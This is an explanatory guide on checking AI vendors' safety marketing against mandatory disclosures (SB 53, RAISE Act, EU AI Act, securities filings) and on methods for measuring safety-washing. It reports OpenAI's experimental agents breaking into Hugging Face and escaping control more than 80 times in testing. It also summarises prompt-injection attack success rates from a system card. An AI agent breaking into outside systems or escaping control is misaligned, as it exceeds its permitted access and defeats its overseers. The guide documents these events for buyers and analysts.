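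The usual reply to all these complaints is that partial assurance is better than none. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may force a vendor to keep records it otherwise would not, and without METR the public would not have learned that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to 2. If critics treat every limited arrangement as a sham, companies may decide it is safer to let nobody in.

Whether the reply holds depends on what the buyer does next. Suppose 100 vendors' assistants each have a serious flaw. The bank's own trial would catch 80 of the flaws, and preparing for certification would lead vendors to fix 20. With the trial alone, 20 flaws get through. With both, 16 do, if the two catch flaws independently. But if the bank sees the certificates and cancels its trial, 80 get through, four times as many as with the trial alone.

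Partial assurance is therefore useful, but it becomes dangerous if it leads a buyer to stop testing. A bank can reasonably let a good SOC 2 report replace some of its own inspection of the vendor's data security, because the accountants have examined the same controls. But it has no such reason to shorten its trial of the assistant's answers, which neither the accountants nor the ISO auditors have checked.

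## Checking marketing against mandatory disclosures

Vendors choose which certificates to show buyers. But the law now requires some AI companies to publish documents about their risks, even when doing so doesn't help sales, and buyers can compare those documents with the sales page.

| Source of the duty | Status in December 2026 | Who must disclose | What the public can read | Maximum penalty |
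|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Risk frameworks and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Risk management documents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Anyone supplying such a model in the EU | A summary of the training data, and little else | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
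| US securities law | In force | Companies that sell securities to the public | Annual reports and prospectuses | No single cap; investors can also sue |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which they can do in the system card.

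Every frontier developer must list a new model's intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions. These entries may be the most useful part of the disclosure for a bank. If the fictional vendor sells its assistant to Somali speakers and the developer doesn't list Somali, the bank can ask the vendor what evidence it has that the assistant works in Somali.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers sales pages as well as official reports, but it would not cover a false claim about a lesser risk, such as a model giving the wrong loan terms. A risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model helps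 to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The California State Assembly's analysis lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the penalty section names only large developers.

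Incident reports are of limited use to buyers. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so buyers cannot look up a particular supplier. The definition also excludes a loss of control that causes no death or injury, unless the incident qualifies on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

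An early dispute shows how hard it can be to hold a company to its own framework. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Because the allegation depends on unclear wording, an analyst should record it as unresolved. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days, with a justification, so the analyst should save each version and check whether later ones weaken an ambiguous promise.

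California's biggest case so far compares OpenAI's public assurances with its private conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its test environments were secure and its monitoring was robust, while failing to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's heading cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53.

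*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, an investigation revealed it, and a buyer reading only the documents that SB 53 makes public might never have seen it.

### New York from January

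New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force, so a vendor that says it "complies with RAISE" in December 2026 is describing preparations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 and amendments that brought it close to California's law on 27 March 2026. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

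From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers of frontier models to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk. For a bank, the most important difference may be who enforces the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to write rules under the Act. Those rules could make the documents more detailed than California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

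### What the EU requires, and who gets to read it

The EU AI Act requires more paperwork than the American laws, but most of it goes to regulators or other companies. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, such as loss of human control.

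A business buyer should ask about the account written for companies that build on the model. The public can't read it, but the fictional vendor should have received it from its model supplier. The bank can ask to see the section on limitations, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the supplier's account is inadequate, the vendor can complain to the AI Office through a channel that the Chinese business news site Yicai described in August 2026. A vendor that has never asked its supplier for the account has little basis for calling its assistant "safe by design".

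A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how model providers can meet these duties and includes a standard documentation form. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a risk framework and a report on each of their most advanced models, but need to publish summaries only if doing so helps assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

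Buyers could easily confuse it with another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed that other code by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A vendor that advertises itself as a "signatory of the EU AI code of practice" may have promised only to label AI-generated content.

The AI Office has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, a much bigger threat than California's. The office may not have the staff to carry out that threat often, since the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

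The rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, will eventually help buyers more because they require a provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A bank could compare that information directly with the sales page. But lawmakers have approved delaying these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Risk factors in securities filings

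A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks of investing in it. These "risk factors" appear in its prospectus and annual reports, which are free on the SEC's website. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company from investors who might later say they weren't warned. The sales department has the opposite incentive, so marketing and risk factors will nearly always differ in tone, and that difference is very weak evidence of safety-washing.

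A warning that "our AI may produce inaccurate results" could appear in almost any software company's filing. It contradicts a claim that a product never makes mistakes, but not a claim of "fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers", because a product with that error rate can still produce inaccurate results. A sentence such as "in March our assistant quoted the wrong interest rate to 4,000 customers" would be far more useful to a bank.

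Companies sometimes describe something that has already happened as a possibility. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that this can mislead investors. An analyst therefore can't tell from "we could experience a security incident" whether the company has already had one, and should ask. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. That concern is closer to AI washing than to safety-washing.

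### What most vendors and consultants need not publish

The fictional vendor probably hasn't trained a frontier model or sold shares to the public. If so, none of the risk documents described above comes from the vendor, and a consultancy that recommends its assistant has none to publish either. California's legislators chose not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, though they noted in SB 53 that these companies' models might need further legislation later.

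Mandatory disclosures leave out most of what a bank wants to know about the finished assistant: how often it gives wrong answers, whether its filters stop attacks, whether it treats groups of customers alike and whether it meets the law. The bank can find out how the model's developer views the risk of biological weapons, but not how often the assistant misquotes a late fee. Advertising law, contract law and the bank's own tests still apply, but the bank has no public document to check the sales page against on these points.

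Two narrower California laws will fill small parts of the gap. One, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post summaries of their training data in 12 categories. Buyers could use these summaries to check claims about training data. According to Goodwin (2026), the law applies to systems released since January 2022, and xAI has sued to overturn it. From 2029, the other law will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that it doesn't require any developer to have an audit.

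California may expand its requirements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI developers, independent testing and wider incident reporting. These were recommendations when the state published them on 18 November, so vendors can't yet comply with them.

### Pairing a claim with a disclosure

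The analyst takes one claim from the claim record, with its date and the product's version, then finds the disclosed statement closest to it in subject, version and date and copies its exact words. If several statements fit, the most specific is usually best, since a test result for the same version is more useful than a general warning written last year. The analyst then gives the pair one of four marks. The examples below are invented.

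| Mark | Sales claim | Disclosed statement | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | "Outside experts tested version 4" | The system card names the testers and version 4 | Check what they tested |
| Narrower | "Resists attacks in every language" | Tests covered English and French | Code as overextended unless the seller has more evidence |
| Contradictory | "Has never leaked customer data" | The annual report describes a leak in 2025 | Ask the seller to explain, then consider "false" |
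| Absent | "Free of bias" | Nothing on bias | Ask for evidence |

"Consistent" means only that the company's two statements are compatible, and both may rest on the same poor test. "Contradictory" means that the two statements can't both be true of the same version at the same time. The sales page will occasionally be the accurate one, for example if the company fixed the problem after writing its annual report. "Absent" is weak evidence against a claim if no law required the company to address the subject, and stronger evidence if one did.

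Suppose the fictional vendor's assistant runs on a model from a large developer that publishes all the disclosures it must. Those documents would probably not mention the assistant's design, its error rate or the vendor's certificate, so the vendor's claims about these count as absent. They would also not show whether the assistant complies with the EU AI Act. The system card might report how often attacks on the bare model succeed, but the bank could pair that figure only loosely with the 99% claim, because the vendor has added its own filters and tools.

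### A pair from November 2025

On 24 November 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 with a web page aimed largely at developers and businesses. The page said the model was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The obvious document to check this claim against is the system card that Anthropic released with the model.

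The relevant test came from Gray Swan, a security company, and used only strong attacks. An attacker with one attempt succeeded about 5% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with about 12% or 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to about a third with ten attempts and to 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so the model resisted some attacks consistently.

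The right mark is "narrower", because the claim covers "any other frontier model in the industry" and the results support the comparison only on one test, at one date, against the rivals that Gray Swan included. The gap is modest, though, and Anthropic printed the results in a chart directly below the sentence.

The sentence is more misleading without the chart. A vendor that copied it alone onto a slide would imply that the model is hard to trick, and many buyers would be surprised to learn that a persistent attacker got through most of the time. Anthropic also reported an attack success rate of about 1% in a separate test of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent with added safeguards, which another vendor could turn into "blocks 99% of attacks". The 1% and the 63% are both Anthropic's figures for the same model, under different conditions. A vendor still using either figure in December 2026 to describe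 a newer model would be making an outdated claim.

SB 53 was not yet in force when Anthropic published these results. Even if it had been, it would not have required them, because its reports concern catastrophic risk. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant send the wrong email does not pose that kind of risk. This comparison depends on figures that Anthropic published voluntarily, and a developer could legally leave such figures out of its next system card.

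### What compulsory reporting did for pollution and safety

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, examined a US government register where electric utilities could voluntarily report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants reported reductions even though their total emissions rose, while emissions from non-participants fell. Because utilities could choose which projects to report, accurate entries could still give a misleading impression of their total emissions.

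*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured this kind of selection in 4,750 companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. It compared the share of environmental indicators a company disclosed with the share of its environmental damage that those indicators covered. A company that reports eight of ten indicators looks less open if the missing two account for most of its damage. The most damaging companies were less selective than others, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is a correlation, and it concerns scrutiny in general, not a legal duty to report. The measure would suit AI vendors well if there were agreement on how much harm each missing test result represents.

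Studies of compulsory reporting mostly measure changes in company conduct. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, studied a 2013 rule that made listed British companies report their emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies not subject to the rule. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, studied a law that made listed owners of American mines include safety records in their financial reports. Safety citations at their mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13% compared with other owners' mines. The records were already public on a government website, so the improvement seems to have come from putting them where investors would see them.

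Mandatory disclosure can also lead companies to move a problem to where they don't have to report it. Since 2010 the US government has required power plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that the covered plants cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned plants below the threshold shifted some emissions to those plants, which did not have to report.

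These results are only partly encouraging for AI. Carbon emissions and mining injuries are defined the same way across companies, but SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and choose its own thresholds for dangerous capability, so two reports can both satisfy the law and be impossible to compare. The power plants are the more worrying precedent, because a developer that must report on catastrophic risk has good reason to focus on that and neglect the everyday failures that banks care about.

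### Greenhushing

Greenhushing is saying less about environmental work than a company truthfully could. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) compared the sustainability practices of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with what they told customers. The businesses mentioned only 30% of what they did, more because they thought talk of sustainability might put guests off than because they feared being sued. The sample is very small.

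Some larger companies also say they are keeping quiet. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 12 countries in 2022, and nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey relies on companies' own accounts, and South Pole sells advice on climate communication.

Canada offers the clearest example of legal risk leading companies to say less. In June 2024, its parliament passed a law requiring companies to have proper evidence for environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, responded by removing the content from its website, citing uncertainty about the new law. The law worked if most of the removed claims were exaggerated, but nobody can tell how much useful information the public lost without knowing which claims were sound.

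Lyon and Maxwell (2011) had predicted this kind of response in *Greenwash*, using a mathematical model of companies whose critics may punish them for exaggerating. In the model, more pressure deters some companies from promoting good results while hiding bad ones. But companies can avoid punishment by disclosing either everything or nothing, and some choose nothing. They lose that option only if the law requires disclosure as well as punishing exaggeration.

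### Whether AI companies will go quiet

SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about catastrophic risk and prohibits misleading statements about it, so they can't avoid the subject. They can still write as little as the law allows and keep their staff from discussing risk in interviews. The good-faith exception reduces the legal risk of speaking openly, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer silence. The law for application vendors is closer to Canada's. It can punish a misleading claim about error rates but doesn't require vendors to publish error rates, so a nervous vendor can drop its numbers.

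One good reason to expect less silence from AI vendors than from tourism businesses is that their customers are more likely to ask. A hotel guest rarely asks about the boiler, but a bank asks about safety directly in its security questionnaire, and a vendor that won't answer may lose the sale. The answers are private, though, so they help only the bank.

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The index changed its questions and its list of companies between those years. The fall also came before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused it. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", Yicai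 reported. OpenAI had at least published something, but regulators depended on its willingness to do so.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead over smaller rivals. A company's support for a disclosure law is a poor guide to how much it will disclose. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

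The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, by letting companies describe their own practices while giving government the means to check them. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic. Moses is more critical, arguing that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and consistently underestimate the threats. Both views are compatible with the first year's record, when the public received many documents but had little means of checking them. An analyst could learn more by comparing each developer's system cards from before and after January 2026 and counting the test results that no longer appear, starting with those that no law requires.

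## Measuring safety-washing across many companies

A buyer who doubts one vendor's claim can ask for the test report, but someone who wants to know how common misleading claims are, or which kinds of company make them most often, has to judge thousands of claims by the same standard. Researchers who study greenwashing and AI washing have tried several ways to do this, with mixed success.

### Agreement between coders

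In the simplest method, two people independently apply the nine claim codes to the same claims. Before relying on the results, an analyst needs to know how much the two agree beyond chance.

Suppose each coder marks 100 claims as either washed or sound.

| | Second coder: washed | Second coder: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: washed | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: sound | 10 | 40 |

The coders agree on 80 claims, an observed agreement of 0.8. But each of them marked half the claims as washed. Two people marking claims at random at that rate would both choose "washed" 25% of the time and both choose "sound" 25% of the time, so they would agree on half the claims by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

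κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Many researchers regard 0.6 as tolerable and 0.8 as good, though these are only conventions.

Kappa can be low when one category is rare, even if the coders usually agree. Suppose two coders label 100 claims. They agree that 5 are washed and 85 are sound, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder calling 5 of them washed. They agree on 90% of the claims, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. It is best to publish the whole table along with the kappa. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders are consistent, since both could make the same mistake, such as treating "unsupported" as "false".

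A third coder can settle the disagreements, ideally without knowing who chose which code. The analyst should calculate kappa before the third coder starts and keep the original codes. *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, a review of 111 studies by Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, warns that other researchers may struggle to reproduce scores that coders reached by consensus. If most disagreements involve one code, its definition probably needs rewriting.

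### A fair sample

An analyst who searches the web for AI safety claims will mostly find the vendors that talk about safety most. Drawing companies at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a government purchasing catalogue, gives a fairer sample. Model developers, application vendors, sellers of filtering tools and consultants make different kinds of claims, so the analyst should sample each group separately and weight the results by group size.

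Claims from the same company tend to resemble each other, so sampling many claims from a few companies gives a less precise estimate than sampling one claim from each of many. If an analyst takes one claim from each of 100 vendors and finds that 20 are safety-washed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 13% to 29%. If the analyst instead takes ten claims from each of ten vendors, and the correlation between claims from the same vendor is 0.2, the 100 claims are worth only 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36, independent claims. With the same 20% washed, the interval runs from about 10% to 36%.

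### Greenwashing measures

The studies that Lublóy and colleagues reviewed used 120 measures of greenwashing by companies. Most measured either selective disclosure (publishing good news and withholding bad) or decoupling (a gap between what a company says and what it does). Only nine studies used actual incidents of greenwashing. The other measures identify companies that are likely to be greenwashing, but don't establish that any of them are.

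Huang and colleagues measure selective disclosure using a list of 20 environmental topics on which a company should report. They calculate the percentage of topics missing from the company's reports and the percentage of its disclosures that are only symbolic, meaning hard to verify and easy to imitate. The score is the geometric mean of the two percentages. An analyst could do the same with 20 safety topics. If a vendor covers 12 of them and 9 of those 12 disclosures are symbolic, then 40% of the topics are missing, 75% of the disclosures are symbolic, and the score is √(40 × 75), or about 55.

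Under this formula, a vendor that covers all 20 topics with empty phrases gets the best possible score, because it has 0% missing and √(0 × 100) is 0. Lublóy and colleagues object more broadly that measures of this family are based only on communication. On the best-known one, a company that halved its pollution without changing its reporting would get the same score as before.

Decoupling measures were much more popular, with 78 studies. Thirty of them used a score that Yu and colleagues published in 2020:

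score = (D − average D) ÷ standard deviation of D − (P − average P) ÷ standard deviation of P

D is a rating of how much a company discloses about its environmental, social and governance record, and P is a rating of how well it performs. Dividing each rating by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies vary, puts the two on the same scale. In this invented example, D averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and P averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20.

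| Company | D | P | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 2 − (−1) | 3 |
| B | 55 | 80 | 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 |

D counts how much a company discloses, whether the news is good or bad. Company A could have reached its 70 by publishing every embarrassing figure it had, which is the opposite of greenwashing. Yet company A's score is positive, which is supposed to indicate greenwashing, and company B's is not.

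The formula can also give the same score to companies that say very different amounts. A company with a D of 40 and a P of 20, which says little and performs badly, scores 1, and so does a company with a D of 60 and a P of 60, which says more than most and has average performance. Because the scores always average zero across the sample, some companies will nearly always score above zero, even if every company is honest.

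Lublóy and colleagues mainly criticise the choice of comparison group. If company A is a steelmaker and the average steelmaker also has a D of 70 and a P of 40, company A is typical of its industry and should score zero. They recommend standardising both ratings within each industry, which only two of the 30 studies did. Rating agencies also disagree about how well the same company performs, so changing the source of P can change which companies look guilty.

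Incident data avoids some of these problems because it records things that have happened. The reviewers think the most promising source is RepRisk, a commercial database built from more than 100,000 public sources, excluding companies' own statements. It recorded 15,039 cases of misleading communication between 2010 and 2021. But the count depends heavily on how cases are identified. The European securities regulator found 257 cases when it searched RepRisk's incident descriptions for the word "greenwashing", and 630 when its experts read the descriptions. Incident databases also over-represent famous companies, because journalists and campaigners watch them more closely. A small AI vendor could mislead its customers for years without appearing in such a database.

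### Cheap-talk classifiers

Reading company reports takes a long time, so researchers have trained language models to do it. For *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) adapted ClimateBERT, a language model for climate text, and ran it on 14,584 annual reports from large listed companies.

The method uses classifiers trained on passages that people have already labelled. One classifier picks out passages in which a company commits itself to some climate action. Another sorts those commitments into specific and vague. *Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for such models, requires a specific passage to contain "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". The measure of cheap talk is the share of a company's commitments that are vague, so a company with 8 vague commitments out of 10 has 80% cheap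 talk.

An earlier version of the work, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), reported less cheap talk where climate initiatives engaged with companies directly. It did not find the same for voluntary disclosure frameworks.

The same technique could sort AI vendors' promises into vague and specific ones. "We are committed to responsible AI" is vague, while "we will publish attack tests in Spanish every quarter" is specific. But a specific statement can be false, and a classifier that gives higher scores to claims with numbers would rank the fictional vendor's "blocks 99% of attacks" above an honest admission that nobody has measured the rate. The classifier would be most useful for finding vague claims and passing the specific ones to someone who can check them.

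Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, applied a similar idea to AI washing. They trained a model from the Chinese company Baidu on about 6,000 hand-labelled sentences from annual reports to separate substantive statements about AI, such as patent counts, from descriptive ones about plans and visions. The model was right more than 85% of the time.

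Their AI-washing index multiplies the descriptive share of a company's AI sentences by the total number of those sentences, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The multiplication cancels the total, leaving only the number of descriptive sentences. A company with 20 vague sentences and 80 substantive ones therefore gets the same score as a company with 20 vague sentences and no substantive ones.

### AI talk and AI walk

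Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared American companies' statements about AI with the makeup of their workforces. The sample covered 721 listed companies between 2016 and 2024.

To measure "talk", Li took the prepared remarks that executives make to investors each quarter and found the words most closely associated with AI in that year. Li then asked ChatGPT questions about each passage, such as whether the company was investing in AI itself or outsourcing the work. Li kept the passages about current in-house investment and calculated their share of the presentation. To measure "walk", Li used employees' résumés to estimate the share of a company's jobs that involved AI.

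Companies that talked more about AI tended to employ more AI staff. But when Li compared each company with itself over time, more talk was not followed by more AI hiring in the next two years, though it had been before 2019. A later conference summary by Li instead defines talk as plans for future in-house investment and reports the same lack of follow-through.

The best part of the study is its check on whether "walk" reflects real work on AI. Companies with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Talk did not predict patents in this way. A measure of safety effort would need a similar check.

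Li's result is about averages, so it does not show that a particular company lied. A company might talk about AI in good faith and then fail to recruit anyone. Li also left out information and technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. That removes most of the companies an enterprise AI buyer would want to know about.

### AWASH

The most ambitious detector so far is AWASH, which Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, tested on 88,412 company-quarters from 4,892 companies listed in mainland China. It works in four steps:

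1. It extracts individual claims about AI from a company's reports.
2. For each claim, it finds the five most relevant images or video segments from the company's own material and estimates whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
3. It compares the claims with patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.
4. It combines the results into a risk score from 0 to 100.

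On data from 2024 and 2025, 89.1% of the company-quarters that AWASH flagged had a washing label (its precision), and it flagged 87.4% of all company-quarters with that label (its recall). The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 0.882. Wen and Guo also ran a trial with 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus. Those who received AWASH's reports finished their reviews 43% faster and found 28 percentage points more of the washing cases. The effect is large, but the trial needs repeating because each group had only about seven analysts.

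The labels are the main problem. Wen and Guo first selected candidates by requiring a company to be in the top quarter of its industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment. AWASH receives data on AI investment, so it can do well at this task by rediscovering the rule, without learning to recognise a misleading claim.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. The rule produced 21,847 candidates, and 10,972 company-quarters were labeled as washing. If all of those came from the candidates, the rule alone would find every one, and about half of its candidates would be correct, for an F1 of 0.67. AWASH does considerably better. It scored 0.818 without the investment data, so it keeps most of its performance. But this version still had data on how much a company talks, which was the other half of the rule.

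Expert review could have removed the circularity, but the experts examined only 8,000 company-quarters. Even if they had labelled all 8,000 as washing, 2,972 of the positive labels would still have lacked expert review.

The number of candidates, 21,847, is also suspiciously high. Only about 22,100 company-quarters can be in the top 25% for talk, so almost 99% of those would also have to be among the lightest investors. Li found the opposite tendency in the United States. Either Chinese companies are very unusual or the paper does not describe the rule accurately.

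Wen and Guo's comparison of their labels with the Chinese securities regulator's findings has a similar fault. They report a precision of 87.6%, but the regulator had confirmed only 1,247 cases. Even if all of them were among the 10,972 positive labels, precision would be 11%. The 87.6% may refer to a smaller group, but the paper doesn't identify one.

Wen and Guo also compare AWASH with what they call a faithful version of Li's method, which scored 0.667. Their version measures investment by patents and research spending, but Li used résumés, so the comparison is not a fair test of Li's approach.

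One of their examples shows why a person should read the flagged claims. A manufacturer said it had "fully deployed" an AI system for detecting defects on all 12 of its production lines. AWASH gave the claim a high probability of contradiction because a company video showed a human inspector reviewing the parts that the AI had flagged. But the manufacturer had not said that it had removed its inspectors, and a buyer concerned about safety might welcome human review.

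Wen and Guo recommend using AWASH to decide which cases experts should review first, rather than to trigger enforcement. They found that 41% of the false alarms they examined involved young AI companies with ambitious but well-intentioned plans.

### When half the flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when what it detects is uncommon. Suppose a detector flags 90% of washed claims (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of sound ones (its specificity). An analyst runs it on 1,000 claims, of which 10% are washed.

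| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flags are wrong. An analyst who published the list of flagged vendors would accuse as many honest ones as misleading ones. The share of flagged claims, 18%, is also nearly double the true rate.

The second problem is easier to fix. If the analyst knows the detector's error rates, the true share is

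(flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1

This recovers the 10% but can't identify which flags are wrong. Somebody has to read the 180 flagged claims to find those, which is still much less work than reading all 1,000. Reading a random sample of the cleared claims as well would show how many the detector misses.

The same arithmetic applies to AWASH. If 12.4% of the company-quarters in its test were washed, as in the whole dataset, its precision and recall imply a specificity of about 98.5%. In a market where only 2% were washed, about 46% of its flags would be wrong.

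### A measure of safety talk and safety action

Applying Li's comparison to safety would require a measure other than AI staff. The obvious candidates are safety spending, safety headcount and research papers, but all three are misleading.

A company decides for itself what counts as safety spending, and could include ordinary customer support or work that mainly makes its models more capable. Headcount doesn't show whether the safety team can delay a release. Counting papers favours large developers that publish regularly, and an application vendor that tests its product carefully may never write one. The vendor with the smaller safety budget might also have the safer product, because an assistant that can only search a bank's public web pages needs less safety work than one that can move money.

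Counting employees works better for measuring AI washing than safety-washing because AI-washing claims are often about the company's investment in AI. A company that boasts about building AI should employ people who build it. Safety claims are usually about how a product behaves, which employee counts can't establish.

Better measures would record actions that are visible to outsiders and awkward for a careless company. These are proposals that nobody has yet validated.

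| Action | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting reports of flaws | Whether the policy covers AI flaws, and how quickly the vendor fixes them | Nobody may read the reports |
| Retesting after a model change | Dated results for each version | The tests may be easy |
| Letting outsiders test and publish | The tester's name, access and right to publish | The vendor may limit what they test |
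| Telling customers about failures | Dated notices and corrections | An honest vendor will seem to have more failures |
| Holding back an unsafe feature | The delay and the stated reason | The real reason may be commercial |

Some of this information is already public. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% explicitly recognised flaws in AI, and many application vendors had generic policies that did not cover AI. A policy doesn't show how a vendor handles the reports it receives, so an analyst would also need to find that out.

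A company's own promises are another starting point. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned AI companies' commitments to the US government into items an outsider could score. To score on the promise to report safety evaluations, for example, a company had to publish tests for severe risks, and tests for bias and offensive language were not enough. This method works less well for vague promises. The companies also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but an outsider can see that a team exists, not how much power it has.

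Easy actions should count for little. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, links ethics washing to easy, low-risk activities such as writing high-level principles. But these activities are not washing in themselves, as the study points out, so an analyst should check whether the company later acted on its principles before counting the activities against it.

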